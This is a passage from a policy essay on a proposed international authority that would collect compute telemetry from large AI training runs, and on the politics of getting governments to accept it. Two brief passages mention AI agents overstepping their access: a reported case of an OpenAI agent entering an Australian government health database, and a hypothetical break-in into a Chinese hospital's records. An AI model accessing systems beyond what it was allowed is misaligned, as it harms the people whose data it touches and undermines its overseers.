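The best reply is that a duty to report does not require developers to slow down. Sending daily records would not delay the hypothetical run at all. If the regulator wrongly held the 20,000 stray chips from day 4 to day 14, the developer would lose 200,000 chip-days, or two days' work by the whole cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, so a two-day delay would hardly matter.

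A rival that learned from telemetry records when a training run would end could plan its own release around that date. American officials may also suspect that a cap on training will follow once monitoring is in place. Governments are much less likely to accept a cap than monitoring, because a government that accepted one could lose a great deal if its rival secretly ignored it.

A simple calculation shows how much the quality of verification affects that decision. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10 points and expects to lose 100 if its rival cheats and is not caught. If the rival is caught in time, the government gains and loses nothing. Let *b* be the chance that the rival cheats and *d* the chance of catching it. The government should join if:

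10 × (1 − *b*) − 100 × *b* × (1 − *d*) > 0

If the authority catches 10% of violations, the government should join only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below 10%. If the authority catches 90%, the government can join even if it thinks the chance is almost 50%. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores that better detection should also discourage cheating. Even so, rivals who deeply distrust each other may be able to accept a reporting duty well before they could accept a cap, and early reporting could provide the evidence they need to estimate *d*.

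Military work is harder to deal with. Russia's draft excludes it, and the Russian outlet 72news reports that the country's ambassador sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI and that the UN has put off its discussion of AI weapons until 2028. The United States and China are unlikely to open their defence computing to each other's inspectors. But a blanket military exemption would leave open the defence-ministry loophole described earlier.

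One possible compromise is to exempt a fixed number of chips instead of a category of work. At the speed assumed for the hypothetical cluster, about 7,900 chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A state with fewer exempt chips could keep them completely secret but could not use them to complete a run above the telemetry threshold within a year. With 20,000 exempt chips, it could complete one in 145 days. Defence ministries may well want more than 7,900 chips just to run finished models, and they would have to reveal how many chips they had if they exceeded the exemption.

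The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partly encouraging precedent. It has helped to keep the number of nuclear states low even though it leaves the weapons programmes of five nuclear powers outside compulsory inspection. But its main purpose was to stop other countries from acquiring weapons. In AI, the countries most likely to demand an exemption are also the ones whose training runs matter most.

### Chips and poorer countries

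If the main penalty for breaking the treaty were losing access to advanced chips, which come mostly from the United States and its allies, China would be relying on its rival's good faith. The United States could withhold chips for commercial or military reasons and claim that China had violated the treaty.

The treaty could reduce this risk by barring suppliers from citing it as a reason to refuse a sale unless the authority had found a breach. A compliant country that was refused chips could then point to its clean record. But the United States would almost certainly keep its separate export controls, so the rule would not guarantee China a supply of chips. As China's own chips improve, it may care less about this and American leverage would shrink, which is an argument for negotiating early.

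Poorer countries fear that the authority will regulate a technology they barely have. In the committee debate, Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful role in making the rules, and Mexico voted for the draft while asking members to respect the existing mandates of the UN's panel and dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to participate properly in the next Global Dialogue. The terms of reference make these countries' travel support dependent on voluntary contributions, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

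Zambia's complaint would be cheap to resolve. Sending two people from each of 100 governments to two meetings a year would cost $2 million, assuming $5,000 per trip. Leaving the hypothetical cluster idle for ten hours costs the same amount. A small fixed share of the authority's budget would cover the travel without relying on donors.

Most of these countries want access to AI, though, and neither a seat at the meeting nor telemetry would provide it. The authority's supporters can reply that, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would place almost no burden on countries without large clusters and would give them earlier warning of dangers that cross borders. Countries with few AI companies of their own do face such dangers. Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. The low burden and earlier warning are fair reasons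 to join, but they may not outweigh an offer of chips or models from a great power.

### Getting past legislatures

In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Two years later it rejected the nuclear test ban, with 48 in favour and 51 against. Opponents of an AI treaty would also argue that it lets foreigners see inside America's most valuable companies.

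A president could avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, but a later president could abandon it just as easily. President Biden's executive order on AI was revoked after 15 months. An agreement between governments also doesn't by itself give a regulator the power to demand logs from a private company, so Congress would probably have to pass a law in any case.

Safeguards like those the United States adopted for the Chemical Weapons Convention could help win over reluctant senators. The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval of that treaty, one of which bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. Congress also required a warrant when the owner of a site refuses an inspection. A telemetry treaty could offer similar protection from the start by keeping detailed logs at the data centre and requiring an American court to approve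 searches that the owner opposes. Judges would need to act within a day or two to meet the deadlines proposed earlier.

Other countries would demand the same concessions. If China also kept every log at home and required a local court's approval for a search, inspectors would depend on courts that are unlikely to overrule the government. The treaty should therefore allow domestic courts to control how inspectors enter a site, but count a refusal or a long delay as a breach.

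### Large companies and concentrated power

Rules often favour companies that already have lawyers and engineers to deal with them. In 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for regulation that would protect their position. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic for the Paris Declaration will not reassure people who share that suspicion.

The size of the effect depends on the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the hypothetical cluster's chips would cost about $139 million. If meters, staff and audits cost $5 million, they would add 3.6% to the cost of that run but 1.2% to the cost of the full 90-day run. Relative to training costs, the smallest covered developer would therefore pay about three times as much for compliance. The authority could remove most of that difference by buying the meters itself and charging fees in proportion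 to computation.

The costs would hardly affect start-ups, which cannot afford a $139 million training run. It is more plausible that large companies would influence later rules, for example by asking for a lower threshold in the name of safety. The authority should have to publish an estimate of the cost to smaller developers before the council votes on lowering the threshold.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a related worry that the authority would harm open development. The Paris signatories recognise that users may remove these models' safeguards, but also that open models are valuable for research. A telemetry duty applies to training whether or not the developer releases the model, so it should do less harm to open development than requiring a licence for release.

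The most serious objection is that an authority able to see and stop the world's largest training runs could itself become dangerous. Its officials might abuse their position, or the governments that control its council might use it to keep everyone else behind. Lovelace's warning about the influence of authoritarian regimes and Russia's complaint about monopoly are both forms of this objection, although each government is worried about the other side.

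A few companies and two governments already control most frontier AI, so refusing to create an authority does not avoid concentrated power. However, a badly designed authority could make the problem worse. The better protection is to limit the authority at first to collection and inspection, so that it could embarrass a developer but not shut down a data centre. Any later power to order a pause should expire after a few years unless the members renew it, while the reporting duty continues. A minority of members large enough to block renewal could then end the pause power if the council misused it.

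### Three ways to begin

A bilateral start would build on the US-China dialogue. The two governments could first agree on what counts as an incident. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese hospital's records. Chinese officials might assume that the American government was responsible. Washington could use the incident channel to explain quickly, and signed records from the laboratory's cluster could show which machines were running during the attack. Without a definition agreed in advance, officials might spend the first hours deciding whether the event was serious enough for a call.

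The United States and China could notify each other before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A good model is the 1988 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Each notice could state only the run's start date, expected duration and number of chips. It would contain no telemetry, but the two governments could check its figures once they had meters they both trusted.

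Of the three routes, only this one could reassure the United States and China about each other without help from anyone else. It would not protect other countries; Australia, for example, would have no forum in which to complain about an American AI agent. A Chinese or American developer could avoid it by training its model in a third country. The channel would also fail if one side refused to answer, as the Pentagon said China did in February 2023 when the American defence secretary called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

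A club of willing states could begin with the Paris signatories. They could require telemetry from large clusters on their own territory, agree on one incident form and test power meters in data centres whose owners volunteer. Their governments also buy a lot of AI, and could make signed records a condition of large contracts. That might reach Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but only as suppliers, since their home government has not joined. The club could not inspect a cluster in Texas without American permission, and it has no comparable influence over Chinese developers that don't sell to its members.

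Even the club's members might not want a single system. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. The members could still accept each other's records if they agreed on a few common fields, such as chip-hours and total computation, and left the rest to national law.

Britain's plan to take AI to the G20 could bring the club's work to the United States, China, India and Russia. But the G20 works by consensus, so any of them could remove a commitment it disliked. A shared incident-reporting form seems achievable there, but a right to inspect data centres almost certainly isn't, at least in 2027.

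The UN route offers the widest participation. According to the Center on International Cooperation, speakers mentioned artificial intelligence in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's main debate in September, compared with five four years earlier. The UN also has a regular forum for the subject, the Global Dialogue, which was due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027, according to the United Nations. The Assembly may then review the terms of the dialogue and the scientific panel at the session that opens in September 2027. Supporters of an authority could use that review to request a technical study of verification, a much smaller step than requesting an agency.

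A majority in the UN General Assembly can also adopt a treaty text that a state has blocked elsewhere. In 1996 India blocked consensus on the nuclear test ban treaty at the disarmament conference in Geneva. Other governments took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. States could then sign the treaty, but India never did.

Acting alone, the UN could produce a respected study, a treaty text and perhaps a preparatory body that tests instruments with volunteers. It could not collect records from a cluster in a country that refused to take part. The General Assembly cannot force its members to join a treaty, and the United States and China can each veto a binding decision in the Security Council.
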